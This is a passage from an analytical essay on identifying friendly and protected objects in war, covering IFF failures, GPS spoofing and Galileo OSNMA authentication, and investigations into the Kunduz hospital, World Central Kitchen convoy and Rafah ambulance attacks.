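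Good evidence supports the Navy's emphasis. Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the strike group, and an oiler shortage had cut a ten-day group exercise to two. The cruiser's crew had not helped plan that night's strikes and did not understand when or how the aircraft would return. Investigators concluded that sailors across the group had "sufficient information and the time required" to prevent the incident, and called the captain's decision "neither reasonable nor prudent". Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* reports that the investigators also criticised the crew for relying too much on the accuracy of the ship's technology.

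But the official summary leaves out part of the explanation, since the investigators' judgement of the captain cites deficiencies in the IFF and the Link 16 position reports. Navy officials told reporters that the IFF problem affected other ships too, and that the service had spent over $55 million since the incident correcting deficiencies in Aegis. The equipment failures help explain why the crew had not identified the jets, and failures of training and judgement help explain why they fired anyway. Because so much of the report is redacted, outsiders cannot say how much difference a working IFF display would have made.

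### The losses of 2026

In March 2026, early in the war between the United States and Iran, Kuwaiti air defences shot down three American F-15E fighters. *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (Valduga, 2026) reports that the Congressional Research Service counts all three as losses to friendly fire. This classification does not establish why the Kuwaiti defences fired.

On 4 December 2026 an American F-16 went down near the Strait of Hormuz, and its pilot ejected safely. US Central Command's preliminary assessment, quoted in *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’* (Slayton, 2026), attributes the loss to "incorrect targeting" by another American aircraft after Iranian drone and missile attacks in the area. *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East* (Toropin, 2026) reports that the Pentagon has adopted the phrase as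 its new term for friendly fire in general, so it does not identify a technical cause. A full investigation is under way. Until investigators publish a cause, the loss is not evidence that IFF failed.

### What a missing reply can prove

A missing reply leaves an aircraft's identity unknown, but simple arithmetic shows how strongly it points to an enemy. Suppose that $F$ friendly and $E$ enemy objects pass a battery, that no enemy can send a valid reply, and that a share $q$ of the friends fails to get one through. The odds that a silent object is an enemy are then

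$$\frac{P(\text{enemy} \mid \text{silent})}{P(\text{friend} \mid \text{silent})} = \frac{E}{qF}.$$

The earlier arithmetic about silent hospitals also applies to silent aircraft. The Defense Science Board counted about 41,000 coalition flights in the 2003 war and nine engagements of enemy ballistic missiles. It said that Mode 4 "performed very poorly", as it had in many exercises, but did not publish a failure rate. If one flight in a hundred had failed to answer, there would have been 410 silent friendly flights and nine silent missiles, so a silent object would have had about a 2 per cent chance of being an enemy. A silent object would have been more likely to be an enemy than a friend only if fewer than about one in 4,600 friendly flights had failed to answer. In the Tornado's case an enemy was probably even less likely, because none of the nine missiles was an anti-radiation missile.

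In this example, the lack of a reply raises the odds of an enemy a hundredfold, from about 1 in 4,600 to 1 in 46. Combined with a flight path that only a missile could follow, that might be enough to identify the target as hostile, but not if the path also fits an aircraft coming in to land. Repeating the query adds little, because a transponder without power cannot answer any query. The crew needs a different kind of evidence, such as a position report over Link 16 or the aircraft's presence in an agreed corridor. The Defense Science Board recommended safe return corridors for this reason. With some 60 Patriot units watching the same airspace, it estimated that they had millions of chances to observe a friendly aircraft, so even a very rare error could kill someone.

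A crew under attack may have only seconds to look for such evidence. They may reasonably fire at an object that is more likely friendly than hostile if a hit would sink a ship with hundreds of people aboard. The US Navy's strict rule for aircraft approaching a carrier rests on a similar judgement. But crews who fire on this basis accept the risk of killing friendly forces, because the lack of an IFF reply does not prove that an object is hostile. In the example from Iraq, firing at every object that did not reply would have meant shooting at 410 friendly flights to stop nine missiles.

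Lack of time does not fully explain either of the two investigated cases. The Patriot crew had a minute to act, and waiting for part of it would probably have saved the Tornado, although the delay would have let a real anti-radiation missile get closer. Aboard Gettysburg, investigators found that the people involved had enough time and information.

Forbidding crews to fire without permission can leave them unable to stop a real attack. After the F/A-18 shootdown in 2003, the US Air Force withdrew Patriot's authority to fire even in self-defence unless an Air Force controller approved the shot. Hawley notes that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for that, so the order in effect removed Patriot from combat. Iraq happened to fire no more ballistic missiles after the order.

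The RAF commander who reviewed the Tornado inquiry proposed two measures that would not cut into the defender's time to react. Every aircraft should confirm after take-off that its IFF answers a real query from a control authority, and the Tornado's cockpit warning should alert the crew to every kind of IFF failure. Both would let a crew discover that their transponder was not replying before a missile battery queried it. If ZG710 never answered a query on its last flight, the check after take-off would have revealed the fault before the aircraft reached Iraq.

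## Satellite navigation: GPS spoofing and Galileo's signed messages

A position report over Link 16 or an agreed return corridor protects a friendly aircraft only if the aircraft's own position fix is correct, and a weapon carrying a list of hospitals it must not hit also needs a correct fix to avoid them. Aircraft, ships, drones and many guided weapons get their position from a global navigation satellite system (GNSS), such as the American GPS or the European Union's Galileo. GNSS signals do not mark anything as protected, but Galileo has to solve a problem that a protective signal would also face. Receivers worldwide must be able to check that a broadcast is genuine without holding a secret that they could use to forge it.

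### Position from arrival times

Each satellite broadcasts a *navigation message*, which gives the satellite's orbit and corrections for its clock, on top of a *spreading code*, a fast pattern of pulses that looks random. The receiver generates its own copy of the code and shifts it until it lines up with the incoming signal. The shift gives the signal's arrival time, which the receiver converts to a distance using the speed of light.

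Ordinary receivers have cheap clocks, and an error of one millisecond would put every distance out by 300 kilometres. The receiver therefore treats its own clock error as a fourth unknown next to its three coordinates, and needs at least four satellites. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Spoofing Attacks against Galileo OSNMA with Time-Synchronization Manipulation*, give the equation for satellite $j$ as

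$$\rho_j = \lVert \mathbf{x}_r - \mathbf{x}_j \rVert + c\,b_r.$$

Here $\rho_j$ is the measured distance, $\mathbf{x}_r$ the receiver's position, $\mathbf{x}_j$ the satellite's position according to its message, $c$ the speed of light and $b_r$ the receiver's clock error. A false signal can change the result by altering the message, which changes $\mathbf{x}_j$, or the arrival time, which changes $\rho_j$.

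Operators of open satellite navigation signals publish the message format and codes so that anyone can build a receiver, but anyone can use the same documents to build a transmitter. The genuine signals are very weak by the time they reach the ground, so a nearby transmitter can easily overpower them.

Military GPS signals use encrypted spreading codes. Someone without the key cannot generate the code, so the encryption protects the signal's arrival time as well as its message. Galileo has a similar service for governments, the Public Regulated Service. The European Union's *Galileo Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA) Service Definition Document (SDD)* (2025) lists it as the only Galileo service that authenticates signals in real time. But encryption does not stop jamming or replay, and it requires secret keys in every receiver, which is also a drawback of IFF. Airliners,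 merchant ships, aid convoys and cheap drones generally have to rely on the open signals.

### Trials, a disputed capture and daily interference

Todd Humphreys of the University of Texas at Austin and his colleagues publicly demonstrated that false signals could mislead civilian GPS receivers. In June 2012, at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico, they deceived a small hovering helicopter drone. It began to descend, and a safety pilot had to take over to prevent a crash. A year later, aboard the 65-metre yacht *White Rose of Drachs* in the Mediterranean, they used false signals to make the yacht appear to drift off course. The crew steered to correct the drift and ended up hundreds of metres from the planned track, while the chart display showed the yacht on course and no alarm sounded.

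The operators consented to both trials, and in the yacht trial the researchers had their equipment on board. The trials showed that the receivers could not distinguish false signals from real ones, but not how easily a stranger could deceive them from a distance.

Iran had claimed a much bigger success in December 2011, when it displayed a largely intact American RQ-170 reconnaissance drone. An Iranian engineer told an American newspaper that Iran had cut the drone's control link and used false GPS signals to make it land. American officials blamed a malfunction. Iran never published evidence that would let outsiders check how it got the drone. A military drone would probably also use encrypted signals, which neither Texas trial tested.

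Interference has since become routine. According to the European Commission's *Observer* (2025), Poland reported 2,732 cases of jamming and spoofing in January 2025, up from around 1,900 in October 2023. Lithuania recorded over 1,000 in a single month, 22 times as many as in June 2024. These figures combine spoofing with jamming, and aircraft with ships, so they do not show how many vehicles followed a false position. The Commission's *Galileo Leads the Way in GNSS Spoofing Protection with OSNMA* (2025) reports that a growing number of users, including some in civil aviation, experience position errors of hundreds of kilometres every day, often without noticing. Jamming usually leaves a receiver with no position, so errors of that size point to spoofing. The Commission says this is most common in the Baltic Sea, the Black Sea and parts of the Middle East.

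### A tag now, the key later

To counter spoofing, Galileo offers civilian users Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA), which lets a receiver check that a navigation message came unaltered from Galileo. Engineers drew up the first designs in 2013, the satellites began test transmissions in 2021, and the service became operational on 24 July 2025.

OSNMA has very little room in the Galileo message. The European Union's signal specification, *Galileo OSNMA SIS ICD* (2022), reserves 40 bits for it in every two-second page, or 600 bits in each 30-second sub-frame. A digital signature of the kind Galileo uses takes 512 bits, so a fresh signature for one satellite's data would fill most of the space reserved in a sub-frame.

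A message authentication code is much shorter than a digital signature, but any receiver that held its key could forge messages. OSNMA avoids this with a protocol called TESLA, in which the satellite sends the code first and discloses the key later. Until then, only the operator can produce a valid code. Once the key is public, receivers no longer accept new codes made with it.

For each set of navigation data $m$, the operator computes

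$$\text{tag} = \text{first 40 bits of } \mathrm{MAC}(K, m),$$

where $K$ is the key that is still secret. Besides the orbit and clock data, $m$ contains the time and the identity of the satellite, so an attacker cannot attach the tag to another satellite's data or to a later sub-frame. The example configurations in the European Union's *Galileo Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA) Receiver Guidelines* (2024) use 40-bit tags and 128-bit keys. For data that a satellite starts to send at noon, the sequence is as follows.

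| Time | Satellite sends | Receiver can |
|---|---|---|
| 12:00:00 to 12:00:30 | Navigation data | Use the data, but not yet authenticate it |
| 12:00:30 to 12:01:00 | 40-bit tag for that data | Store the tag |
| 12:01:00 to 12:01:30 | 128-bit key for that tag | Check the key, recompute the tag and compare |

The receiver finishes checking the data within 90 seconds of when the data began to arrive. The satellites send data, tags and keys continuously, so a new result can follow every 30 seconds. One sub-frame has room for a key and six tags. Some of the tags authenticate data from other satellites, which is useful because only some satellites transmit OSNMA at any moment.

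Forty bits is short for a cryptographic code, but a forger has to guess the tag before the key is public and cannot test the guess in advance. The chance that a random guess is right is

$$2^{-40} = \frac{1}{1{,}099{,}511{,}627{,}776},$$

or about one in 1.1 trillion. A forger who made one guess in every sub-frame for a whole year would make 1,051,200 guesses and would have roughly a one-in-a-million chance of getting a single tag accepted.

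### A chain of keys

The receiver must also make sure that the disclosed key came from Galileo. The operator prepares the keys as a chain. It picks a random secret $K_N$ and applies a one-way function $F$, built from a cryptographic hash, again and again:

$$K_i = F(K_{i+1}), \qquad K_0 = F^N(K_N).$$

Computing $K_i$ from $K_{i+1}$ is easy, but going the other way is practically impossible. The satellites disclose the keys in the reverse of the order in which the operator computed them, so nobody can work out the next key from those already disclosed. To check a new key, the receiver applies $F$ to it and compares the result with the key it already trusts. A receiver that missed a key, for example while under a bridge, can compute it from any later key.

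The last key computed, $K_0$, is the root key, which the operator digitally signs. One signature therefore covers the whole chain, and the satellites can send it in pieces over several sub-frames. They broadcast a newer signed root key at least once a day. A receiver that has just started has to apply $F$ at most about 2,880 times, once for every 30 seconds of the day, to connect the current key to a signed one.

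To check the signature, the receiver needs Galileo's public key. It can download this key, or receive it from the satellites and check it against a short stored value. The satellites can also announce that a key has been revoked and send a replacement, so a receiver without an internet connection usually still finds out. A hospital cut off by shelling would benefit from a similar arrangement.

OSNMA also avoids two weaknesses of IFF. The European GNSS Service Centre's *Galileo Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA)* notes that receivers must protect their stored cryptographic material against alteration but need not keep it confidential. An enemy who captures a receiver therefore can't use that material to forge signals. The receiver also only receives and doesn't transmit, so nobody can observe it checking a signal.

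### Why the receiver needs a clock

Late disclosure protects the receiver only if the receiver can verify that a tag arrived before the key became public. Suppose that at 12:01:30 a forger takes the newly disclosed key, writes false navigation data, computes a valid tag and sends both with the time 12:00:30. A receiver with the right time rejects the signal because its timestamp is a minute old, but a receiver whose clock is a minute slow accepts it.

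The guidelines therefore require the receiver's clock and the time in the signal to agree to within 15 seconds. Galileo also sends slow tags for receivers with less accurate clocks. The keys for these tags arrive five minutes later than usual, and the limit is 165 seconds. In the example above, the key for a slow tag would arrive between 12:06:00 and 12:06:30. A receiver that cannot meet the 165-second limit must not use OSNMA.

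Galileo's authentication depends on the receiver's clock, so an attacker can target the clock. Many devices set their clocks by satellite navigation, but the European Union warns that the time a receiver computes from authenticated data is not authenticated. If the receiver resets its clock to a false time, later forged messages can pass the authentication check. The EU's guidelines suggest using a separate clock or a secure network connection instead.

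Wang and colleagues tested what happens when an attacker can alter a receiver's clock. They attacked two commercial and two software-defined receivers, all with OSNMA, and manipulated each clock to agree with the false signal. They report that all their attacks passed authentication and gave the receivers positions and times of the attacker's choosing, although forged signals could only imitate a time in the past. None of the attacks broke the cryptography by guessing a tag or a secret key. The attacker needed a way to alter the clock and a transmitter strong enough to drown out the real satellites, so the result applies mainly to receivers that take their time from an unprotected source.

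### A signed message with an unsigned arrival time

Even with a perfect clock check, OSNMA authenticates only part of what a receiver uses to calculate its position. The satellite can sign its orbit and transmission time, but not the signal's arrival time, which depends on where the receiver is. A valid signature therefore verifies the origin of the message but not how long the signal took to arrive, and the receiver needs those travel times to calculate its position.

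Replay exploits this. If someone picks up the signals of all the satellites with one antenna and rebroadcasts them, every signal reaches the victim with the same extra delay $d$. The victim's equation becomes

$$\rho_j = \lVert \mathbf{x}_a - \mathbf{x}_j \rVert + c\,(b_r + d),$$

where $\mathbf{x}_a$ is the position of the antenna that picked up the signals. The delay looks exactly like a clock error, so the receiver computes the position of that antenna instead of its own. Every tag is valid, because every message is genuine. The clock check does not help much either. It tolerates 15 seconds, in which light travels 4.5 million kilometres, while a rebroadcast may add only a few milliseconds.

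Engineers at the receiver maker Hexagon tested a prototype at Jammertest, a live jamming and spoofing trial at Bleik, Norway, in September 2023. Pirsiavash, Broumandan and Kennedy report in *OSNMA* that the prototype raised the alarm whenever the testers broadcast invented navigation data or altered the OSNMA bits. When the testers rebroadcast genuine signals instead, the prototype reported the messages as authentic but computed a false position. It had no additional check on the time. A receiver that was already tracking the satellites, or that had precise time from another source, might have noticed the delay caused by rebroadcasting.

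Receivers with OSNMA can reject an old recording if their clock is right, but a quick rebroadcast can get through. The European Commission's *Observer* therefore overstates the protection when it describes these receivers as able to reject "counterfeit or replayed signals". The European Union's own guidelines state that a position computed with OSNMA "cannot be considered authenticated", because nobody has verified the distances to the satellites.

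The guidelines list other checks that a receiver can add, such as looking for sudden jumps in position, unusual signal strength, or movements that the vehicle could not make. Several antennas can reveal the direction a signal comes from, which helps because real satellite signals arrive from across the sky, while a single spoofing transmitter sends all its signals from one direction. An odometer or an inertial sensor, which measures acceleration and rotation, gives evidence that does not depend on radio.

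Authentication is also not always available. In tests in Calgary, Canada, a prototype built by Pirsiavash and colleagues authenticated 99.87 per cent of genuine messages on an open rooftop over 24 hours, 97 to 98 per cent in residential and ordinary urban streets, and under 79 per cent among the towers of the city centre. In the remaining city-centre cases, the prototype had not received enough data to decide. A receiver that treated every unauthenticated message as false would have rejected about a fifth of the genuine ones there, with no attacker present. Jamming in Norway also cut availability sharply.

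### What Galileo permits, and what it plans

The service definition restricts OSNMA to "purposes that have no impact on the safety of human life" unless certified or otherwise approved systems complement it. The European Union rates its protection as sufficient for consumers and professionals but below governmental standards, and does not plan to certify receivers. Relying on OSNMA alone to decide whether a drone is above a hospital would be well outside these terms.

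According to the European GNSS Service Centre's *Celebrating one year of Galileo OSNMA* (2026), all newly registered trucks and buses in the EU have needed a tachograph with OSNMA since December 2025. The tachograph records driving times, and its position data help to enforce the rules. Romania is also one of the first countries to require authenticated Galileo positions on new patrol vessels. The International Civil Aviation Organization has only begun to standardise OSNMA for future aircraft.

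To authenticate the distance as well, Galileo is developing the Signal Authentication Service (SAS). It uses a second Galileo signal, whose spreading code is encrypted. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *GalSAS-SDR-SIM*, describe how it is meant to work:

1. The operator selects short pieces of the encrypted code that the satellites will transmit later. It encrypts them again with keys derived from future OSNMA keys and publishes the result in files.
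2. The receiver downloads the files in advance but cannot read them yet.
3. At the times given in the files, the receiver records a short sample of the encrypted signal.
4. When the satellites disclose the OSNMA key, the receiver decrypts the piece of code and looks for it in the recorded sample. If the code is there, with the expected delay, the receiver accepts the distance measurement as authentic.

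A forger cannot imitate the encrypted code in advance, so false arrival times are much harder to create. But the receiver can only check the signal afterward, which is little use to a missile in its last seconds of flight. The receiver also needs a connection at some point before the mission to get the files. Encryption by itself does not prevent an attacker from rebroadcasting all the signals together, because the receiver's recorded sample would then contain the genuine code. The receiver would have to notice that the signals arrived late, which requires precise time or another source of position.

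SAS was still under development in August 2026. Researchers and manufacturers had little access to real SAS signals, so Wang and colleagues built their simulator from public documents. Its results apply to that reconstruction, not to the finished service.

### The American Chimera project

The US Air Force Research Laboratory designed Chimera for a newer civilian GPS signal. Like OSNMA, Chimera authenticates the navigation message, but it also inserts secret marks into the spreading code of the same open signal and later gives receivers the means to check them. The marks tie the message to the signal whose arrival time the receiver measures.

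Pirsiavash and colleagues describe the general principle behind such schemes. The satellite has its complete message and signature before it sends them, so it can expand the signature into a pattern of code that neither the receiver nor a forger can predict. The receiver stores the incoming signal and checks it for the pattern once it has the signature.

A Chimera receiver could in principle get everything it needs from the GPS signal, whereas an SAS receiver needs files from a server. But Chimera requires satellites that can produce the marked signal. It is still experimental, and the laboratory chose it as one of the designs to try on NTS-3, a navigation test satellite that went into orbit in August 2025. GPS users cannot rely on it as a service, and in September 2025 the European Commission wrote that no GNSS provider other than Galileo offered open authentication to civilians.

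GPS users may get message authentication from Europe first. EUSPA's *Galileo Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA)*, a page by the EU agency that runs the service, says that OSNMA will also carry authentication data for GPS navigation messages. This would let receivers detect forged GPS messages, but attackers could still falsify the arrival times of GPS signals by replaying them, as they can now with Galileo.

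### Coordinates on a no-strike list

Armed forces keep *no-strike lists*, which contain the coordinates of hospitals, schools, places of worship and other sites that they must not attack. A list suits machines because it does not depend on painted markings, daylight or a working transmitter. It can still fail for ordinary reasons, as in Kunduz in 2015, when an American aircraft attacked a hospital whose coordinates American forces had. Spoofing can also make a list fail when every entry is correct, by giving the machine a false position for itself.

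Suppose an ammunition depot stands 600 metres east of a hospital, and a false signal makes a weapon's receiver report a position 600 metres east of the true one. The weapon steers toward the depot's coordinates, but when its receiver shows that it has reached them, it is over the hospital. Checking the target against the no-strike list would not prevent this, because the depot's coordinates are not on the list.

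A drone that picks its own targets by camera can go wrong in the same way. It calculates a building's coordinates from its own position and the building's direction and distance. With the same error in its position, a drone looking at the hospital computes the coordinates of the depot, compares them with the list and finds no match.

Weapons with encrypted military receivers are harder to mislead this way than cheap drones with civilian ones. On those drones, OSNMA would expose a forged navigation message but not a quick rebroadcast of genuine signals, so a valid tag does not prove that a drone's calculated position is correct. Its operators need a second source of position, such as an inertial sensor or a comparison of the camera image with a map, and a rule that the drone does not attack when the two positions do not match. This rule would also call off some lawful attacks when nobody is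 spoofing, because inertial sensors drift and maps go out of date.

A false position for the observer can also undermine the binding check on a hospital's signed broadcast. The observer then mistakes a genuine emblem for a replay from somewhere else, and can accept a replayed emblem as coming from the right place.

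## Physical emblems and signals, and three attacks on protected sites and vehicles

No-strike lists supplement an older method of protection, in which the hospital or ambulance itself displays a sign. Annex I to Additional Protocol I contains the technical rules for these signs. Its 1993 amended version, printed in the UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Annex I to the Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions* (1996), covers painted emblems, lights, radio, radar and underwater sound. None of these signals carries cryptographic proof of who sent it. Forgery was not the problem in the three attacks described below, on a hospital in Afghanistan and on aid workers and ambulances in Gaza, but in both Gaza cases the attackers said they had believed Hamas was using the vehicles.

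### Beyond the painted cross

An emblem should be as large as appropriate and visible from as many directions as possible, particularly from the air. Medical units may light it at night. Even in good light, an infrared camera may miss an emblem in ordinary paint, because many red paints absorb little near-infrared light and a red cross can look almost as pale as its white background. The annex recommends painting the red over a black primer, which absorbs this light and keeps the cross dark. The primer may not help with a thermal camera, which detects the heat surfaces give off, because the cross and its background are usually the same temperature. The annex allows other materials that technical instruments can recognise, but doesn't specify any.

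Medical aircraft may identify themselves with a blue light that flashes 60 to 100 times a minute, and no other aircraft may use it. Hospital ships and medical vehicles should show flashing blue lights too. On land and at sea, however, the light is reserved for medical transport only if the warring parties agree, so a police car may also flash blue. Sweden rejected the amended rule on lights partly because field experiments had shown that blue glass domes absorb more heat than domes of other colours and can shatter in the cold air at high altitude.

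A medical transport can also announce itself by radio, sending an urgency signal and then a message in English with its call sign, position, intended route, expected times, and the number and type of vehicles. For medical aircraft, the parties can reserve a code in secondary surveillance radar, the civil question-and-answer system that grew out of IFF. Hospital ships may also use radar transponders, with codes that the authorities assign and report to all parties. A hospital ship can identify itself to submarines by transmitting the letters YYY in Morse code under water, followed by its call sign.

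The original annex, published by the ICRC (1977), made these signals optional and called a visual signal the best way to identify a medical aircraft, with radio and radar as supplements.

Every party has to be able to recognise the signals, so their form is public, and anyone with suitable equipment can copy them. Once notified of a transponder code, the parties know which number to expect, but not whether the aircraft sending it is the right one. The closest thing to authentication in the annex is the identity card for medical staff, which a guard at a checkpoint can examine but a pilot can't. The card has a photograph, an expiry date, and the issuing authority's stamp and signature, and the warring parties send each other a specimen when fighting begins. The photograph links the card to its holder, and the stamp is evidence that the card is genuine, provided the stamp is hard to forge.

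Civil aircraft and ships also broadcast their identity and position without waiting for a query, aircraft through ADS-B (automatic dependent surveillance–broadcast) and ships through AIS (automatic identification system). Neither system authenticates its messages, so a receiver cannot tell whether the sender is aboard the craft it names. In June 2021 the naval analyst H I Sutton reported in USNI News that AIS tracks showed a British and a Dutch warship leaving Odesa at night and approaching the Russian naval base at Sevastopol. Live webcams showed both ships still moored in Odesa. An observer who relied on AIS alone could be misled about a hospital ship in the same way.

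### Kunduz, October 2015

In the early hours of 3 October 2015, an American AC-130U gunship attacked a trauma hospital run by the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) in Kunduz, Afghanistan. According to the charity's internal review, MSF (2015), staff had emailed the hospital's coordinates to American and Afghan authorities four days earlier, and the US Department of Defense and the US Army had confirmed receipt. The day before the attack, staff had put two MSF flags on the roof. The hospital was one of the few buildings in the city with full electricity on the night of the attack. MSF later put the death toll at 42.

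US Central Command's *Summary of the Airstrike on the MSF Trauma Center in Kunduz, Afghanistan* confirms that the hospital was correctly entered on the no-strike list, but the crew had no ready access to the list in flight. Campbell (2015), the American commander in Afghanistan, added in *Statement on the Kunduz MSF Hospital Investigation* that the crew radioed its target's coordinates to headquarters a minute before firing. Headquarters had the list, but nobody there noticed that the coordinates matched the hospital's.

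The intended target was a Taliban-held building about 400 metres away. Bangor Daily News (2016) reported that a surface-to-air missile had forced the aircraft to change course, and that a soldier on the ground then described the target to the crew over the radio. The hospital roughly fitted the description. Recordings show the crew had some doubts about what they were hearing. After observing the hospital for 68 minutes, they nevertheless fired 211 rounds over half an hour, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Leadership Failures at Many Levels*.

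Accounts of the hospital's markings differ. The investigators concluded that it had no internationally recognised symbol, such as a red cross or red crescent, that the crew could readily see at night. Slate (2016) reported that Joseph Goldstein, a New York Times journalist who had covered the attack from Afghanistan, disputed this. The gunship's footage might have settled the question, but the US had not released it. Both accounts may be partly right, because MSF's flag is not a protective emblem, and a flag that is obvious by day may not show up on a night sensor.

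An MSF representative telephoned the NATO-led mission at 2:19 a.m., 11 minutes after the firing began. The warning passed through several levels of command. According to the American account, the attack ended at about 2:38, but MSF estimated that it lasted an hour or more.

MSF also questioned whether the Americans had mistaken one building for another. Two days before the attack, an American official in Washington had asked whether many Taliban were "holed up" in the hospital. MSF replied that it was full of patients, including wounded Taliban, whom the law protects. In its review, MSF asked whether the attacking forces believed the hospital had lost its protected status. Staff reported no armed fighters in the compound and no fighting nearby that night. The official's question shows that somebody in the US government had suspicions about the hospital, but not that the gunship's crew shared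 them. MSF acknowledged that it did not know what had happened inside the military chain of command. It called for an independent investigation, but the American and Afghan governments had not agreed to one when it published its review.

CENTCOM (2016) reported that some personnel had failed to comply with the law of armed conflict, but did not call this a war crime because the investigation found no intent to attack a hospital. The US disciplined personnel and began loading the no-strike list into aircraft systems before take-off.

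### The World Central Kitchen convoy, April 2024

On the night of 1 April 2024, the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) struck three vehicles of the American food charity World Central Kitchen (WCK) in Gaza, killing seven people, including an Australian citizen. Air Chief Marshal Mark Binskin examined the case for the Australian Government in the *Special Adviser Public Report on the Government of Israel's Response* (2024). He interviewed both sides and watched 90 minutes of unedited drone video, without sound, but he had no investigative powers and relied on voluntary cooperation.

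WCK had given the IDF a detailed plan that included the vehicles, the route and photographs of the staff. Israeli liaison officers forwarded it to the IDF's Southern Command, but the details never reached the brigade or the drone operator watching the convoy. The escort vehicles had WCK logos on their roofs, which the drone operator couldn't see in the dark. The food trucks had no WCK markings, to make looting less likely.

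The drone video showed a guard on one of the trucks firing into the air. WCK had arranged for unarmed guards, and Binskin could not establish why some had weapons. Brigade officers took the shots as a sign that Hamas was hijacking the convoy. At the warehouse, between two and four gunmen mingled with other people around the escort vehicles, and a drone operator thought a WCK driver was putting a gun into one of the vehicles. The IDF acknowledged the next morning that the operator had been mistaken.

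The brigade asked for permission to attack the vehicles outside the warehouse. Higher command refused because the vehicles were too close to the aid trucks, and the division commander banned further strikes around humanitarian convoys that night. When the escort vehicles drove away, brigade staff decided that the situation had changed and that they could now attack. The gunmen were in another vehicle, which went north. A drone followed it to a second warehouse, where the IDF did not attack the men because there was too little time to strike before they went inside.

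The three WCK vehicles went the other way, and the IDF hit them one after another within four minutes, as survivors fled from one vehicle to the next. The brigade did not identify the second and third vehicles again before firing on them, which broke the IDF's own rules. Binskin attributed six of the seven deaths to that violation.

During the drive to the warehouse, the liaison office had begun trying to reach WCK about the armed men. It got through to the charity's headquarters in the United States, which texted a colleague in Gaza, who replied that the guards had "fake guns". The exchange seems to have continued after the strikes. Binskin thought direct communication with the convoy would probably have cleared up the confusion in time.

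The IDF attributed the strikes to mistaken identity. In an April 2024 statement, reproduced by Airwars, it said a commander had wrongly assumed the gunmen were inside the escort vehicles. In August 2026 it announced that there would be no criminal investigation and, as Israel National News' *IDF releases findings in 5 major Gaza incidents* (2026) reported, added that the vehicles had left the agreed route. Binskin had already concluded that their turn towards Rafah played no part, because the brigade had decided to fire before the vehicles turned.

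WCK rejected the explanation from the start, calling the strikes a direct attack and saying that everybody at the IDF knew its movements. The Australian Greens' *Binskin's report whitewashes Israeli attack on World Central Kitchen aid workers* (2024) called for an independent war crimes investigation. In 2026, Australia's foreign minister said the country was "outraged" that Israel would not prosecute, according to Xinhua's *Australia "outraged" over Israel decision to clear soldiers* (2026). British media had reported that a senior brigade officer involved in the strikes had signed a letter calling for restrictions on aid to Gaza, and Binskin left that matter to Israel's military prosecutor.

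Because the plan was not passed on, the brigade could have been unaware of what other parts of the IDF knew, but that does not excuse firing on the second and third vehicles without checking them. The letter is evidence of the officer's attitude to aid, but it does not show that he recognised the vehicles as WCK's.

### The ambulances near Rafah, March 2025

Before dawn on 23 March 2025, Israeli troops waiting in ambush in Tel al-Sultan, near Rafah, opened fire on ambulances, a fire engine and UN vehicles. They killed eight Palestine Red Crescent workers, six civil defence workers and a UN employee. The IDF says six of the dead belonged to Hamas, but the Red Crescent, the civil defence service and the UN agency reject this claim.

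At first the IDF said the vehicles had approached without headlights or emergency signals. It withdrew this claim after a video emerged from the phone of one of the dead paramedics. DW examined the footage and found the convoy's signal lights clearly visible in the dark.

The IDF's *Summary of the Examination Into the Incident Involving Rescue Teams and Vehicles* (2025) describes three shootings. In the first, troops fired at what they took for a Hamas vehicle. Israel National News added that the troops saw an ambulance's flashing blue and red lights and mistook it for a Hamas police car. About an hour later, surveillance reported five vehicles approaching fast. The deputy battalion commander thought they were bringing Hamas reinforcements and ordered his troops to fire as the occupants got out. The IDF blamed "poor night visibility" for his failure to recognise the ambulances, and Ynet's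 *IDF says Gaza paramedic deaths came from ambush targeting Hamas vehicle* reported that an officer said he had not seen their lights. About 15 minutes after the second shooting, the troops fired at a UN vehicle in breach of orders.

Earshot and Forensic Architecture, two research groups that reconstruct violent incidents, reached a very different conclusion in *Israeli Executions of Palestinian Aid Workers and Efforts to Conceal Evidence* (2026). Using satellite images to model the terrain and echoes in recordings of the gunfire to locate the soldiers, they placed the soldiers on high ground with an unobstructed view and concluded that the lights and markings would have been clearly visible. They counted at least 910 shots, found no sign of an exchange of fire, and determined that soldiers had shot some of the workers at close range.

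Earshot and Forensic Architecture also cite the Israeli newspaper Haaretz, which reported that the IDF had left important findings out of its published summary. When investigators reconstructed the scene with the commanding officer, they found that the troops could have seen the flashing lights from their position. The unit had also received a warning to expect more ambulances.

The IDF found no evidence of executions, and its investigators said the soldiers realised their victims were unarmed only when they reached the vehicles (The Times of Israel, *Investigation finds no evidence rescue workers were executed*). The Red Crescent called the IDF's report "full of lies" (Al-Monitor, 2025). The accounts also differ on how the convoy approached. In August 2026 the IDF still said that troops had been told of vehicles arriving at high speed (Ben Kimon and Crissy, 2026, *IDF orders criminal probes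 into Hind Rajab and Rafah paramedic killings*), but Frankel and Magdy (2026, *Israeli military launches criminal probes into killings of Hind Rajab*) describe video of the vehicles driving slowly with their lights flashing.

The evidence against the visibility explanation is strong. To show that its troops did not fire indiscriminately, the IDF pointed out that other ambulances had passed unharmed that night, but this also suggests that the troops could recognise an ambulance in the dark. The deputy commander is a weak witness because the IDF dismissed him partly for giving an incomplete and inaccurate report. After the shootings, troops crushed the vehicles and buried the bodies, which destroyed evidence. The IDF conceded that crushing the vehicles was wrong but denied trying to conceal anything. Even if the commander saw the lights clearly, that doesn't prove what he believed about the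 people inside. Military prosecutors ordered a criminal investigation in August 2026.

### Four failures, and what authentication could change

*The sign was invisible to the sensor.* This happened with the logos on WCK's roofs and perhaps with MSF's flags. The remedy is a sign the sensor can detect, and Binskin recommended markers that work by day and night. A radio beacon would also work in the dark. Authentication affects whether an army will rely on these signs, though it doesn't make them easier to detect. If any fighter could copy the beacon, troops who already suspect that the enemy is posing as aid workers would have little reason to trust it.

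In Kunduz and in the WCK case, the charities had given correct information to the right authorities, who had accepted it, but it did not reach the shooter. A digital signature on that information would have made no difference, because nobody doubted where it came from. Loading the no-strike list into the gunship and sending the convoy plan to the brigade would have helped more.

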